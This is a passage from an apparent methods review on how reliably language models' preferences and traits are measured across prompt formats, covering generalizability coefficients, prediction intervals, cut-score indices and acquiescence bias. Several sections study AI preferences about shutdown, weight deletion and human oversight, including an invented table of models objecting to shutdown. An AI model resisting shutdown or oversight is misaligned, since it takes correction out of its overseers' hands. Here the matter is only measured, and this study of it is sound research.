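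Hung concludes that a study with a single format reproduces about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. This is true only of the part of the profile that sets a model apart from the others. The outcome component, 0.1883, is the variance from the ordering that all five models share, and the formula for G leaves it out. If the question is only how one model orders the 15 outcomes, the shared ordering counts as signal and the format-by-outcome component counts as error. The signal is then 0.1883 + 0.0279 = 0.2162. The coefficient rises from 0.051 to 0.21 for one format and one replicate, which is still poor, and from 0.348 to 0.65 for five of each.

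The models' similarity also keeps Hung's G low. The five models' averaged profiles correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.95, so there is little difference between them to measure in any format. As with the ICCs above, a more varied set of models would probably have given a higher coefficient with the same formats.

### The 87.6 percent

Hung's main result is the share of model-specific variance that depends on the format:

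0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876

The numerator is how much a model's distinctive ordering of the outcomes changes with the format, and the denominator is that amount plus the part that stays the same. The part that stays the same is the remaining 12.4 percent, which is also the G a study would reach with one format and unlimited replicates, because there would be no replicate noise.

This share would not be zero even if formats had no effect on preferences, because the formats measure with different precision. A forced-choice score uses 30 comparisons per cell, while a ramp has only five levels, so the same preferences can produce slightly different results. Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one set of preferences per model determined the answers in all five formats. The share averaged 0.278, with a 95th percentile of 0.365 and a maximum of 0.442. The observed 0.876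 is far above this range. The range depends on how much the simulated models differed from one another, since the same distortion takes up a larger share when the real differences are small.

The share also stayed high when Hung removed parts of the data. It ranged from 0.813 to 0.934 with one format removed at a time, and from 0.784 to 0.925 with one model removed at a time. It fell to 0.777 without the four outcomes for which the verbal ramp varied something other than intensity, such as probability or delay.

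### Agreement within format families

The formats fall into groups that give similar results. Hung averaged each outcome's score over all eight models and correlated these averages between formats. The forced choice and the prediction of a forced choice correlated at 0.99, and the numerical and verbal ramps at 0.86. But the forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and at −0.29 with the verbal one. With only 15 outcomes, a correlation of −0.29 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it is better evidence that the two formats don't agree than that they rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

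Because these profiles average over models, the correlations mostly reflect the format-by-outcome component, the effect a format has on all models alike. They don't directly explain the 87.6 percent, which concerns differences between models.

The grouping of formats into families casts doubt on the projection of 38 formats. Decision studies assume that new formats are drawn at random from the same universe as the old ones. Adding 33 variants of the forced choice would add little information if they agreed with one another as closely as the existing two do. The signal may also be smaller than estimated. The model-by-outcome component is in effect the average overlap between formats over all ten pairs, and in two of those pairs both formats belong to the same family. If the model-specific scores correlated at 0.62 within those two pairs and at zero in the other eight, the estimate would still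 be about 0.0279. In that case nothing specific to a model would carry over from one family to another, and no number of new families would be enough to reach 0.80. Correlating the model-specific part of the scores within and between families would test this.

Hung had predicted that all the correlations would be positive, because higher scores were supposed to mean greater willingness to accept an outcome in every format. Two were negative, both involving the verbal ramp. The published version of that ramp covered only unfavorable outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for the favorable end, and acknowledges that an error there could have reversed some scores. An error that reversed the entire ramp would not explain the disagreement, because correcting it would make the ramp's correlation with the numerical ramp −0.86. An error that affected only the favorable outcomes is harder to rule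 out. The 87.6 percent doesn't depend on either error, since the share stays above 81 percent whichever format one removes.

### From human oversight to weight deletion

The average over 15 outcomes hides large differences between them. Hung also analyzed each outcome separately, with models as the object of measurement. These are six of the results, with G for five formats and five replicates:

| Outcome | Model | Model × format | Residual | G |
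|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.223 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.240 | 0.769 |
| Properties of a successor | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.346 | 0.746 |
| Shutdown | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.295 | 0.305 |
| Running as parallel instances | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.238 | 0.255 |
| Deletion of weights | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.490 | 0.000 |

Models differ fairly consistently in how willing they are to accept human oversight. For that outcome, G = 0.154/(0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.894. This coefficient applies to an average over five formats, though Hung takes it to mean that a different format would reproduce the result. G would be 0.63 for a single new format with five replicates and 0.36 for a single answer. The 0.894 also comes from only five models and is the highest of 15 coefficients, so luck may have raised it. Such coefficients can be uncertain: *Safety Under Scaffolding*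 (2026), which also tested five models, reports a G of 0.251 with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879.

Low coefficients can have different causes. The models hardly differ on running as parallel instances in any format, so there is little to measure. Within each format, they differ more on the deletion of their weights than on any other outcome, but these differences change so much between formats that none of them holds across formats. A researcher who used only one format for weight deletion would see large gaps between models and could easily mistake them for dispositions.

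Three more outcomes had an estimated model component below zero, which Hung set to zero. They were a cut in computing resources, the ability to exit a distressing conversation, and memory across conversations. For these outcomes, the five formats could not separate lasting differences between models from noise, so the zeros don't show that models are indifferent to them.

Some of these outcomes matter for existing policy. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of retired models, and to interviewing models before retirement and publishing their answers. It has also given some Claude models the ability to end distressing conversations. Hung's evidence suggests that a preference about weight deletion expressed in one such interview would tell us little about how the model compares with other models when asked in a different way.

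The evidence comes from a small study that Hung, an independent researcher, ran alone during a research sprint in August 2026, collecting the answers in 102 minutes. The balanced analysis excludes Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4 percent of the scored questions. Its scorable answers to the exchange-rate question were all exactly zero, which left no profile to analyze. Hermes 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama, gave usable answers to only 37.1 percent of questions, partly because many of its replies hit the length limit. Llama 3.1 70B also had gaps. Restricted maximum likelihood could have kept more of the data, but it would not have fixed the lack of variation in Claude's answers.

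The balanced data still include Gemini, although 96 percent of its exchange-rate answers were also zero. Standardizing scales up the few nonzero answers until they vary as much as a full profile, which can make noise look like an effect of the format. This may have contributed to the main result but can't account for it, because the result held up when Hung removed the exchange-rate format.

Hung's design is also limited because it used only one template for each format. A difference between the forced choice and a ramp could come from the response method or from the wording, and the study can't separate the two. It also didn't vary the deployment context or the entity whose preferences the question was about.

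### Other tendencies divide differently

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of analysis on a task unrelated to model welfare. They asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. They counted the ideas, and an automated system rated each one's originality from 1 to 5.

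| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Model × prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Between runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Here the models account for a large part of the variance. For originality, a single run of a single prompt has a G of 40.94/(40.94 + 12.07 + 10.56) = 0.64. G leaves out the 36.43 percent of the variance due to the prompt alone, because that effect raises or lowers all models' scores together. The index of dependability includes it and is only 0.41. One prompt can therefore rank models by originality fairly well but give a poor estimate of how original any of them is. For the number of ideas, prompts matter little, so the two coefficients are nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.51.

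The 36.43 percent is weak evidence about neutral changes of format, because several of the prompts were meant to change the result. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Haase and colleagues also tested a paraphrase, a formatting change, a different order of information and added typos, and originality under these four was about the same as under the basic prompt. A study limited to such changes would probably have found a much smaller prompt component.

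The interaction was still large enough to matter for some models. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second in originality under every prompt. Grok 4.1 came first under the prompt about the most creative person but fell as low as 11th under others. A researcher could describe Gemini as original from almost any one of these prompts, but a description of Grok would need to name the prompt. Every prompt asked about a plastic bottle, so the study can't show whether either result would hold for another object, such as a brick.

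Both of these studies treat differences between models as the signal, but *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) treats them as error because the patient is the object of measurement. Lin combined 11 open models with different wordings, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, each of which rated 189 clinical interviews for symptoms of depression. Stable differences between patients explained 10.5 percent of the variance in summed symptom scores, while the choice of model explained 30.0 percent. The index of dependability was 0.11 for one model, one wording, one answer format and one version of the transcript. Averaging over all 11 models, five wordings and three answer formats raised it to only 0.53.

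The same data can also be used to measure the models' leniency, meaning how readily each model rates people as depressed. For that purpose, the 30.0 percent is signal. The answer format shifted some models more than others, and this interaction accounted for another 15.8 percent. About a third of the variance in leniency, 15.8/(15.8 + 30.0), therefore depended on whether the model answered with digits, letters or letters in reverse order.

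One can calculate this share for each of the tendencies:

| Tendency | Share of model-specific variance that changes with the format |
|---|---|
| Preferences among 15 outcomes (Hung) | 88% |
| Leniency in rating depression (Lin) | 34% |
| Originality (Haase and colleagues) | 23% |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 17% |

Part of the contrast comes from the studies' designs. Hung changed the whole method of response, while Haase and colleagues kept the task and changed the instructions, and Lin's figure covers only the way a model marks its answer. Hung's standardization also removed each model's overall level, which is what the other three rows measure. The models that Haase and colleagues compared ranged from 12 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems, so they could be expected to differ more. We would need one experiment, with the same models and equally varied formats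 for each tendency, to show whether preferences about shutdown and memory are less stable than a habit of producing long lists.

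## How can a single model be judged on its own?

Intraclass correlations, rank correlations and G all measure how well scores distinguish one model from another. They come from psychological testing, which, as Ye and colleagues note, measures individual differences. If every model has a tendency to the same degree, there are no differences to measure, so the coefficients fall to about zero even if each model shows the tendency in every format.

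Here is how often three invented models object to shutdown, in percent:

| | Format A | Format B | Format C | Format D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 91 | 88 | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Model 2 | 89 | 92 | 90 | 93 | 91 |
| Model 3 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 90 | 90 |

All twelve rates lie between 88 and 93, so the models clearly object to shutdown in these formats. But MS(models) is 1.3 and MS(residual) is 4.4, so the estimated variance between models, (1.3 − 4.4)/4, is negative. The researcher sets it to zero, which makes the ICC and G zero as well. The average Spearman correlation between formats is −0.25.

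By contrast, three models that object 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time on average would have an ICC of 0.90 even if each model's rate varied across formats with a standard deviation of 10 points, far more than it does here.

Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, recommend a different statistic for individuals, the *conditional standard error of measurement*. It is the standard deviation of one test taker's scores over repeated measurements, in the units of the score. For a language model measured in a new format each time, the equivalent is the standard deviation of its scores across formats, which is 1.8 points for model 1. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, also warns that coefficients almost always need to be reported with error variances.

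### Sign consistency

The simplest check on a single model is to count the formats in which its tendency points the same way:

sign consistency = formats on the more common side of the neutral point / all formats

On the political quiz used by Röttger and colleagues, for example, GPT-3.5 and Mistral each had a sign consistency of 1 on both axes.

A high share of formats agreeing in direction is weak evidence when few formats are tested. If each format pushed the model in a random direction, at least eight out of ten would agree 11 percent of the time, and all five out of five would agree 6 percent of the time. Even if ten randomly drawn formats all agree, up to 26 percent of all formats could point the other way, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit below 5 percent requires 59 formats that all agree.

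The meaning of the count also depends on the neutral point. Taking the sure payment half the time is neutral only if a chooser maximizing expected value would do the same. If the sure payment is worth more than the gamble's expected value in 70 of 100 choices, a model that takes it 60 times is leaning toward risk.

Sign consistency ignores the size of a tendency, so a model at 51 percent in every format scores the same as a model at 95 percent. Sampling noise can also easily make a weak tendency look inconsistent. With 20 answers per format, a model whose true rate is 55 percent everywhere will fall below half in about a quarter of the formats, even though the format has no effect on it.

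### An interval for the next format

Suppose a researcher measures how often one model takes the sure payment in ten formats. The mean rate is 0.62 and the standard deviation between formats is 0.15. Two intervals are possible, where s is the standard deviation, m is the number of formats and t is 2.26 for ten formats and 95 percent coverage:

confidence interval for the mean = mean ± t × s / √m = 0.62 ± 0.11

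prediction interval for a new format = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/m) = 0.62 ± 0.36

The confidence interval for the model's average rate over all acceptable formats runs from about 0.51 to 0.73, which supports the claim that this average is above one half. The prediction interval for the rate in one further format runs from about 0.26 to 0.98. If the rates follow a normal distribution, there is about a 23 percent chance that the rate in the next format is below one half.

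Reporting only the confidence interval can therefore make a tendency look much more robust than it is. Testing more formats makes this worse, because the confidence interval keeps shrinking while the prediction interval does not. With 100 formats and the same mean and standard deviation, the confidence interval would be 0.59 to 0.65, but the prediction interval would still be 0.32 to 0.92. The prediction interval from ten formats would stay above one half only if the standard deviation were about 0.05 or less.

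Generalizability theory usually supplies an interval for a person's universe score, which is their expected average over all the tasks and raters a test could have used. In Brennan's example of a writing test, a person's average over three essays and two raters has an absolute standard error of 0.35. Adding and subtracting 0.35 gives a 68 percent confidence interval for the person's universe score, but not for the mark that a new rater would give to a new essay. The standard error is also calculated for a randomly selected person, so the equivalent figure for models may not fit a particular model. For example, Grok was much more sensitive to format than the average model in the creativity study by Haase and colleagues. Judging a single model therefore requires a standard deviation calculated from its own scores.

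Sampling noise can account for some of the standard deviation between formats. If each of the ten rates came from only 20 independent answers, noise would account for about half of the variance, and the real standard deviation between formats would be about 0.11. A researcher who wants to predict the model's underlying rate in a new format should subtract the noise variance first.

Formats that belong to families create a more serious problem. The ten rates could be five forced choices close to 0.76 and five rating formats close to 0.48. The mean and standard deviation are still 0.62 and 0.15, but no format gave a rate near 0.62. The model mildly favors the sure payment in one family and is roughly neutral in the other. To predict the rate in a new family, the researcher has only two observations, and a 95 percent prediction interval based on them covers the whole scale.

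### Dependability at a cut score

Many claims about a model only require it to be above or below some line. Teachers face the same problem when they decide whether a student has mastered a subject, and Brennan and Kane proposed an index for such decisions in 1977. It adds the distance from the cut score to the usual formula for dependability:

index at the cut = (Var(M) + (average − cut)²) / (Var(M) + (average − cut)² + absolute error)

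This average covers all the models. If the cut equals the average, the squared distance is zero and the formula gives the ordinary index of dependability. The further the average lies from the cut, the less likely a given amount of error is to put a model on the wrong side.

For the three models that object to shutdown, the average is 90.3 and the absolute error for a single format is about 4.4. With a cut at 50 percent, the squared distance between the average and the cut is 1,627, so the index at that cut is 1,627/1,631, or 0.997. The ordinary index of dependability for the same data is zero. In *Using Generalizability Theory to Estimate the Dependability of Individual Cut Scores*, Vispoel, Chen and Lee (2025) found a difference in the same direction for people. Decisions at a cut on a neuroticism scale could be more dependable than the scale's scores as a whole.

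The index can be high even when the test cannot tell one subject from another, and some psychometricians have criticized it for changing with the cut. Brennan answered that the index at a cut describes how dependable the decisions are, including chance agreement, while the ordinary index describes what the test contributes to them. If every model objects to shutdown about 90 percent of the time, a researcher could correctly classify the next model without testing it. That makes the test poor for screening models, but it doesn't weaken the claim that these models object to shutdown.

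The formula can be adapted to one model by dropping Var(M) and using that model's own average:

index for one model = (average − cut)² / ((average − cut)² + variance between formats)

With the mean of 0.62 and the standard deviation of 0.15 from the ten formats, the result depends heavily on the claim:

| Claim about the model's rate | Distance from cut | Index, one format | Chance that a new format contradicts the claim |
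|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 4% |
| Above 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 23% |
| Above 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 45% |

The same data firmly support the claim that the model takes the sure payment more than 30 percent of the time, but hardly support the claim that it does so more than 60 percent of the time. Averaging over ten formats divides the variance between formats by ten, which raises the index at 0.50 from 0.39 to 0.86. These figures are slightly too high, because the square of an estimated distance is, on average, larger than the square of the true distance. Subtracting the variance of the estimated mean from the squared distance lowers them to 0.35 and 0.84.

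The variance between formats includes shifts that a format would cause in every model. An older coefficient by Livingston ignores the corresponding differences in difficulty between test items. Brennan and Kane's index includes them, so it is lower than Livingston's unless all the items are equally difficult, according to the documentation for Lertap 5, a program for analyzing tests. The stricter index is the right one here because a study of one model can't separate a shared shift from the model's own reaction to a format, and either could move the model across the cut.

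Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory: 1973–1980*, thought that for decisions about mastery, any such coefficient matters less than the probabilities of passing someone who should fail and failing someone who should pass. The last column of the table is closer to these probabilities than the index is, and it is easier to interpret. But it assumes normally distributed rates, which would be a bad assumption for the two format families above.

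### Separating intent from wording

A model can be consistent across formats because it pays no attention to the question. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, developed a test that would detect this, although they were studying understanding and not dispositions. They count a model as having a world model if prompts with the same intent lead to the same distribution of answers and prompts with different intents lead to different ones. For one model, they split the variance of its answers into three parts:

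total variance = variance between intents + variance between wordings of one intent + variance between repeated answers

Dividing each part by the total gives what they call purpose sensitivity, articulation sensitivity and model uncertainty. Their summary measure leaves out the repeated answers:

meaningful variability share = purpose sensitivity / (purpose sensitivity + articulation sensitivity)

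They tested five open models on 15 everyday questions. Each question had three versions that differed in one detail, such as how many 10-foot trucks it takes to move 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes. To get rewordings, they had GPT-4o-mini translate each question through two other languages and back into English, checked that the intent had survived, and kept the 50 most varied results. With 50 answers to every prompt, each model gave 7,500 answers per question. These are the results for the trucks:

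| | Due to number of boxes | Due to wording | Due to repetition | Meaningful variability share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.928 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.805 | 0.023 | 0.173 | 0.97 |

Wording explains less than 5 percent of the variance in the smaller model's answers, but the number of boxes explains even less, so the low share for wording does not show that the model is consistent. Shares of variance also don't show how large the effects are. The total variance was 3,410 for the smaller model and 2.43 for the larger one, so the effect of wording had a standard deviation of about 13 trucks in the smaller model and a quarter of a truck in the larger one.

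To apply this method to a tendency, a researcher could vary something that should affect it. For caution, that could be the size of the sure payment, with format taking the place of wording. Suppose a model is offered $6, $10 or $14 instead of an even chance of $20 or nothing. It takes the sure payment 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time, respectively, and for each amount its rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between formats. The variance between amounts is 0.06 and the variance between formats is 0.01, so the meaningful variability share is 0.06/0.07, or about 0.86.

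A second model takes the sure payment 60, 62 and 64 percent of the time at the three amounts, with a standard deviation of only 5 points between formats. It is more consistent than the first model, but its share is 0.10. If the researcher had offered only $10, the two models would have looked about equally cautious. Testing all three amounts shows that the second model barely responds to the money, and it may be reacting to a word such as "guaranteed".

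A low share doesn't always count against a disposition. A model might be so cautious that it took the sure payment every time, which would leave no variance between amounts. The researcher would then have to lower the payment until the model switched. The share also rises when the amounts are further apart, just as an ICC rises when the models are more varied, so it can't be compared between studies that used different amounts.

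The share also doesn't show whether a model avoids or seeks risk. A model that switches to the sure payment at $5 avoids risk and one that switches at $15 seeks it, but both could score 0.86. It would make sense to first use the share to check that the model is responding to the content, then estimate the switching amount in each format and calculate a prediction interval for it. Mikaelson and colleagues already estimate a switching amount for a gamble over tokens.

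Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that their method uses only means and variances, so it can miss other differences between two sets of answers. This limitation doesn't matter for a choice between two options, because the rate of choosing one of them describes the whole distribution. For answers with no natural order, such as a choice among several values, they offer a version based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. This version calculates how much knowing the intent reduces that unpredictability, and how much further it falls when the wording is also known.

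### Personas as respondents

Researchers can also apply the standard coefficients to a single model by running it many times and treating each run as a separate person. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* with six models and a questionnaire on 19 human values, collecting sets of 300 completed questionnaires. With only the standard instructions, the runs either hardly differed or gave inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. For one model at temperature zero, some values had no variance, so the researchers couldn't compute the correlations they needed.

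Rozen and colleagues got answers more like those of a human population by assigning the model personas. In the most successful prompt, they told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as "protecting the natural environment from destruction or pollution". The model then gave high scores to that value and related ones, and low scores to conflicting ones. They compared the pattern of correlations between values with the pattern in human data. The mismatch was 0.10 to 0.23 with these personas and 0.42 to 0.92 with the standard instructions.

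As in the persona experiments by Kovač and colleagues, reliability here means that the model keeps its personas distinct. Suppose a researcher tells a model to be cautious in half of its runs and reckless in the other half. If it takes the sure payment 80 percent of the time when told to be cautious and 20 percent when told to be reckless, the variance between personas is 900. With an error variance of 50, the reliability is 0.95. A model that took the sure payment 58 percent of the time in every run, regardless of the instructions, would have a reliability of zero, although its behavior is much better evidence of a disposition. The coefficient is still useful for simulating survey respondents.

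The same data can be used to study the model itself if the persona is treated as a facet, a switch that Shavelson and Webb discuss as symmetry. Researchers can then test whether a tendency survives a change of persona. If it doesn't, that means little, because the researcher told the model to behave like someone else. A tendency that does survive can also be hard to interpret. Under many of the prompts that Rozen and colleagues used, the models' average ranking of the 19 values correlated above 0.8 with the ranking that people typically give. This could be a stable ordering that belongs to the models, but a good imitation of 300 different people would produce the same average.

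## Can a measurement be reliable and still not reflect a disposition?

Suppose a model answers 4, meaning "agree", to every statement on a five-point questionnaire. It scores 4 out of 5 for anxiety on a scale whose ten statements all describe an anxious person, such as "I worry about things". Its answers match perfectly, and would still match if the researcher paraphrased the statements or repeated the test. But the model would also answer 4 to "I keep my cool", so its score isn't evidence that it is anxious.

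That statement is *reverse-keyed*, meaning that agreeing with it counts against the trait. A researcher scores it as 6 minus the answer, so the model's 4 becomes a 2. If five of the ten statements are reverse-keyed, the model gets five 4s and five 2s, for an average of 3, the midpoint of the scale. A moderately anxious respondent would also score 3, but this model's answers contain no information about anxiety.

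The model has a *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of a scale or one labeled option regardless of what the item says. The best-known kind in people is acquiescence, which means agreeing with whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10 percent for its size in human surveys. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some language models strongly favor yes and others strongly favor no.

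### How bias raises Cronbach's alpha

Researchers usually check whether the items on a scale belong together by measuring its *internal consistency*, the degree to which respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others. The most common statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k items,

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Cronbach's alpha can be high even when the answers have nothing to do with the trait. It is calculated across several respondents, which here are models. Suppose the models differ only in response bias, with a variance of 1, and random noise adds another 1 to the variance of each answer. Each of ten items then has a variance of 2, for a sum of 20. If all the items are scored in the same direction, a model's bias enters its total ten times, so the total has a variance of 10² + 10 = 110. Alpha is then 10/9 × (1 −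 20/110) = 0.91, which most psychologists would call excellent.

With five reverse-keyed items, the bias raises five scores and lowers the other five, so it cancels out in the total. The total's variance is then 10, all from noise, so alpha is 10/9 × (1 − 20/10) = −1.11. If the models instead differed only in the trait, alpha would be 0.91 no matter how many items the researcher reversed.

| Reverse-keyed items out of ten | Alpha if models differ only in bias | Alpha if models differ only in the trait |
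|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| 5 | −1.11 | 0.91 |

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues built a test on this difference. They model an answer x as

x = m + k × (θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's position on the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The key, k, is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Because k multiplies θ but not b, the trait shifts answers by equal amounts in opposite directions on forward and reverse items, while the bias shifts all answers in the same direction.

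Averaging a respondent's raw answers over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

forward average = θ + b

reverse average = 2m − θ + b

Half the difference between these averages gives the trait, and half their sum gives the bias:

trait estimate = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

bias estimate = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − m

Here are three invented models that would look equally anxious on a questionnaire with only forward items:

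| | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model B | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) computed an earlier measure, "agree bias", which equals twice the bias estimate above. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but close to zero for the average person in a sample of about a million. GPT-4 was still within the human range, since about one person in nine had a larger agree bias.

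With many respondents, a researcher can also find out whether they differ mainly in the trait or in the bias. Differences in the trait move the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions, and differences in bias move them together. If the trait and the bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages is Var(b) − Var(θ). When the noise is negligible, each average has a variance of Var(θ) + Var(b), so the correlation between them is

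r = (Var(b) − Var(θ)) / (Var(b) + Var(θ))

Rearranging gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = Var(b) / (Var(θ) + Var(b)) = (1 + r) / 2

Respondents differ only in the trait when r is −1 and only in bias when r is +1. The bias share is (1 + r)/2, so an r of 0.68 gives a share of 0.84. Any remaining noise pulls r toward zero and the share toward one half.

### 56 models and 29 scales and tasks

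Meyer and colleagues tested 56 instruction-tuned models. Of these, 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They used 29 scales and tasks. Five came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with a nearly even mix of forward and reverse items, and the other 24 measured risk-taking. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people on the personality items and 1,507 people on the risk measures. The models answered at temperature zero, with each item in a fresh conversation.

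These are the correlations between forward and reverse averages on the personality questionnaire:

| Trait | People | All 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variance between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent between people. Five models, like the one in the opening example, gave the same number to every item. Excluding them lowers the bias share only slightly, to about 78–87 percent.

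Like an ICC, a bias share depends on how much the respondents differ in the trait, so a share of 84 percent doesn't mean that 84 percent of a model's answer is bias. The share would be high for models with nearly identical traits even if their biases varied no more than people's.

This can't be the whole explanation, because many of the models also had large absolute biases. Their trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, so their similarity doesn't seem to hide a strong shared disposition.

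Internal consistency follows the pattern in the alpha table above. Meyer and colleagues use the term *response orthogonality* for the share of items on which the trait and the bias favor opposite answers. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the average inter-item correlation was near zero and some alphas were negative, as low as −0.52. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the proportion of reversed items correlated with the average inter-item correlation at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. A researcher could therefore predict almost perfectly how consistent the models would look from the proportion of reversed items, without knowing what the scale measured.

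The relationship hardly changed when Meyer and colleagues let the models see earlier items, used answer probabilities instead of generated text, or flipped the response scale for every item. It was about as strong in the larger half of the open-weight models as in the smaller half. Removing reverse items that contain a negation, which language models often mishandle, also left the personality correlations almost unchanged.

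There is less evidence from behavior, since only three of the 29 are choice tasks. In one of them, the risky option was in one position when the gambles involved gains and in the other when they involved losses. A model that avoided risk with gains and sought it with losses would pick the same position throughout and look biased toward it, even if it had no preference for that position.

### Smaller biases in proprietary models

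The headline shares mostly describe small open models, half of which had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Among the open models, bias fell only slightly as size increased, and the trend wasn't statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models did better. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, but more weakly, and ten models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

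Averaged over the scales with reversed items, the size of the bias was 0.23 for proprietary models, 0.48 for open models and 0.09 for the average person. The figure for people probably understates how biased individuals are, because tendencies to agree and to disagree cancel out in an average over thousands of people, whereas each model's bias counts in full.

A model's profile can depend on which items a researcher picks. The model that always answers 4 looks anxious if only forward items are scored and calm if only reverse items are scored. Meyer and colleagues computed both kinds of profile for each model and found substantial differences between them, even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4. The differences were larger for risk-taking than for personality.

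The biases were fairly stable in direction and size, especially within a single questionnaire. A model's habit of choosing high numbers could therefore count as a kind of disposition, but not the one the questionnaire is meant to measure. Some models leaned toward high answers and others toward low ones, so a general tendency to please users can't easily explain the pattern.

### Are the questionnaires at fault?

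Meyer and colleagues don't conclude that language models lack dispositions. They tested each model only in its default state, covered only two domains, and left out habits such as preferring the ends or the middle of a scale. Many of the items were also written for respondents with a body and a social life. If "I like to go to parties" means nothing to a model, the response format alone may determine its answer. Sühr and colleagues make a related argument about *measurement invariance*, the requirement that a test relate to the underlying trait in the same way in every group that takes it. The models' answers didn't group into the five factors found in people, so the same score may mean something different for a model than for a person.

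Using simpler material is one way to test whether the questionnaires are the problem. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting or how moral each word is, with five ratings per word. They split the variance into agreement between models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, its reactions to individual words, and noise. Reactions to individual words accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 percent for pleasantness to 34.0 percent for association with gender. A model's unusual ratings on one quality were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other qualities than from other models' ratings.

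This is good evidence that models can differ in ways that a constant bias doesn't explain, but it doesn't show dispositions in the sense used here. Each quality had only one prompt, so the analysis attributes to the model even reactions that would disappear under another wording. The analysis also removes only a constant shift, so differences could remain because a model uses the ends of the scale more than others do, which raises its ratings of some words and lowers its ratings of others. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist in context or predict behavior.

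### Reliable personality scores from the same questionnaire

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, reached a much more favorable conclusion using the same 300-item questionnaire. They tested 18 models and required an alpha of at least 0.70, along with two related coefficients. Google's Flan-PaLM 540B had alphas of 0.95 to 0.98. Its scores also correlated at 0.90 on average with its scores on a second Big Five questionnaire.

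Acquiescence can't easily explain these alphas, because the questionnaire is nearly balanced and acquiescence alone would have given values near or below zero. The base model PaLM 62B did have alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, but another coefficient, McDonald's omega, was nearly 1 for the same answers. Omega measures how far one common factor accounts for the answers, and a response bias can act as such a factor. Reporting only omega could therefore have made this model appear highly reliable.

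The two studies can both be right because they compare different respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues gave each model 1,250 prompts that combined 50 short biographies with five instructions and five wordings of the response scale. One biography describes someone with depression and anxiety who rarely goes out, and another describes a happy person who sings. The high alphas show that a model answered forward and reverse items consistently as the person in the prompt. As with the personas discussed earlier, this shows that the model can keep its characters distinct, not that it has a personality of its own. Meyer and colleagues used no biographies, so the differences they measured were between the models themselves.

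More recent studies also report stable profiles. Fedorinina and colleagues describe theirs as "coherent and relatively stable", but didn't check them against behavior. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports profiles that differ between models but share high scores for helping others and low scores for dominance and harmful intent. A model that agreed with every item would endorse the harmful ones too, so the content of the items must have affected the answers. But a trained preference for admirable answers would produce the same pattern.

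### When models recognize what a question measures

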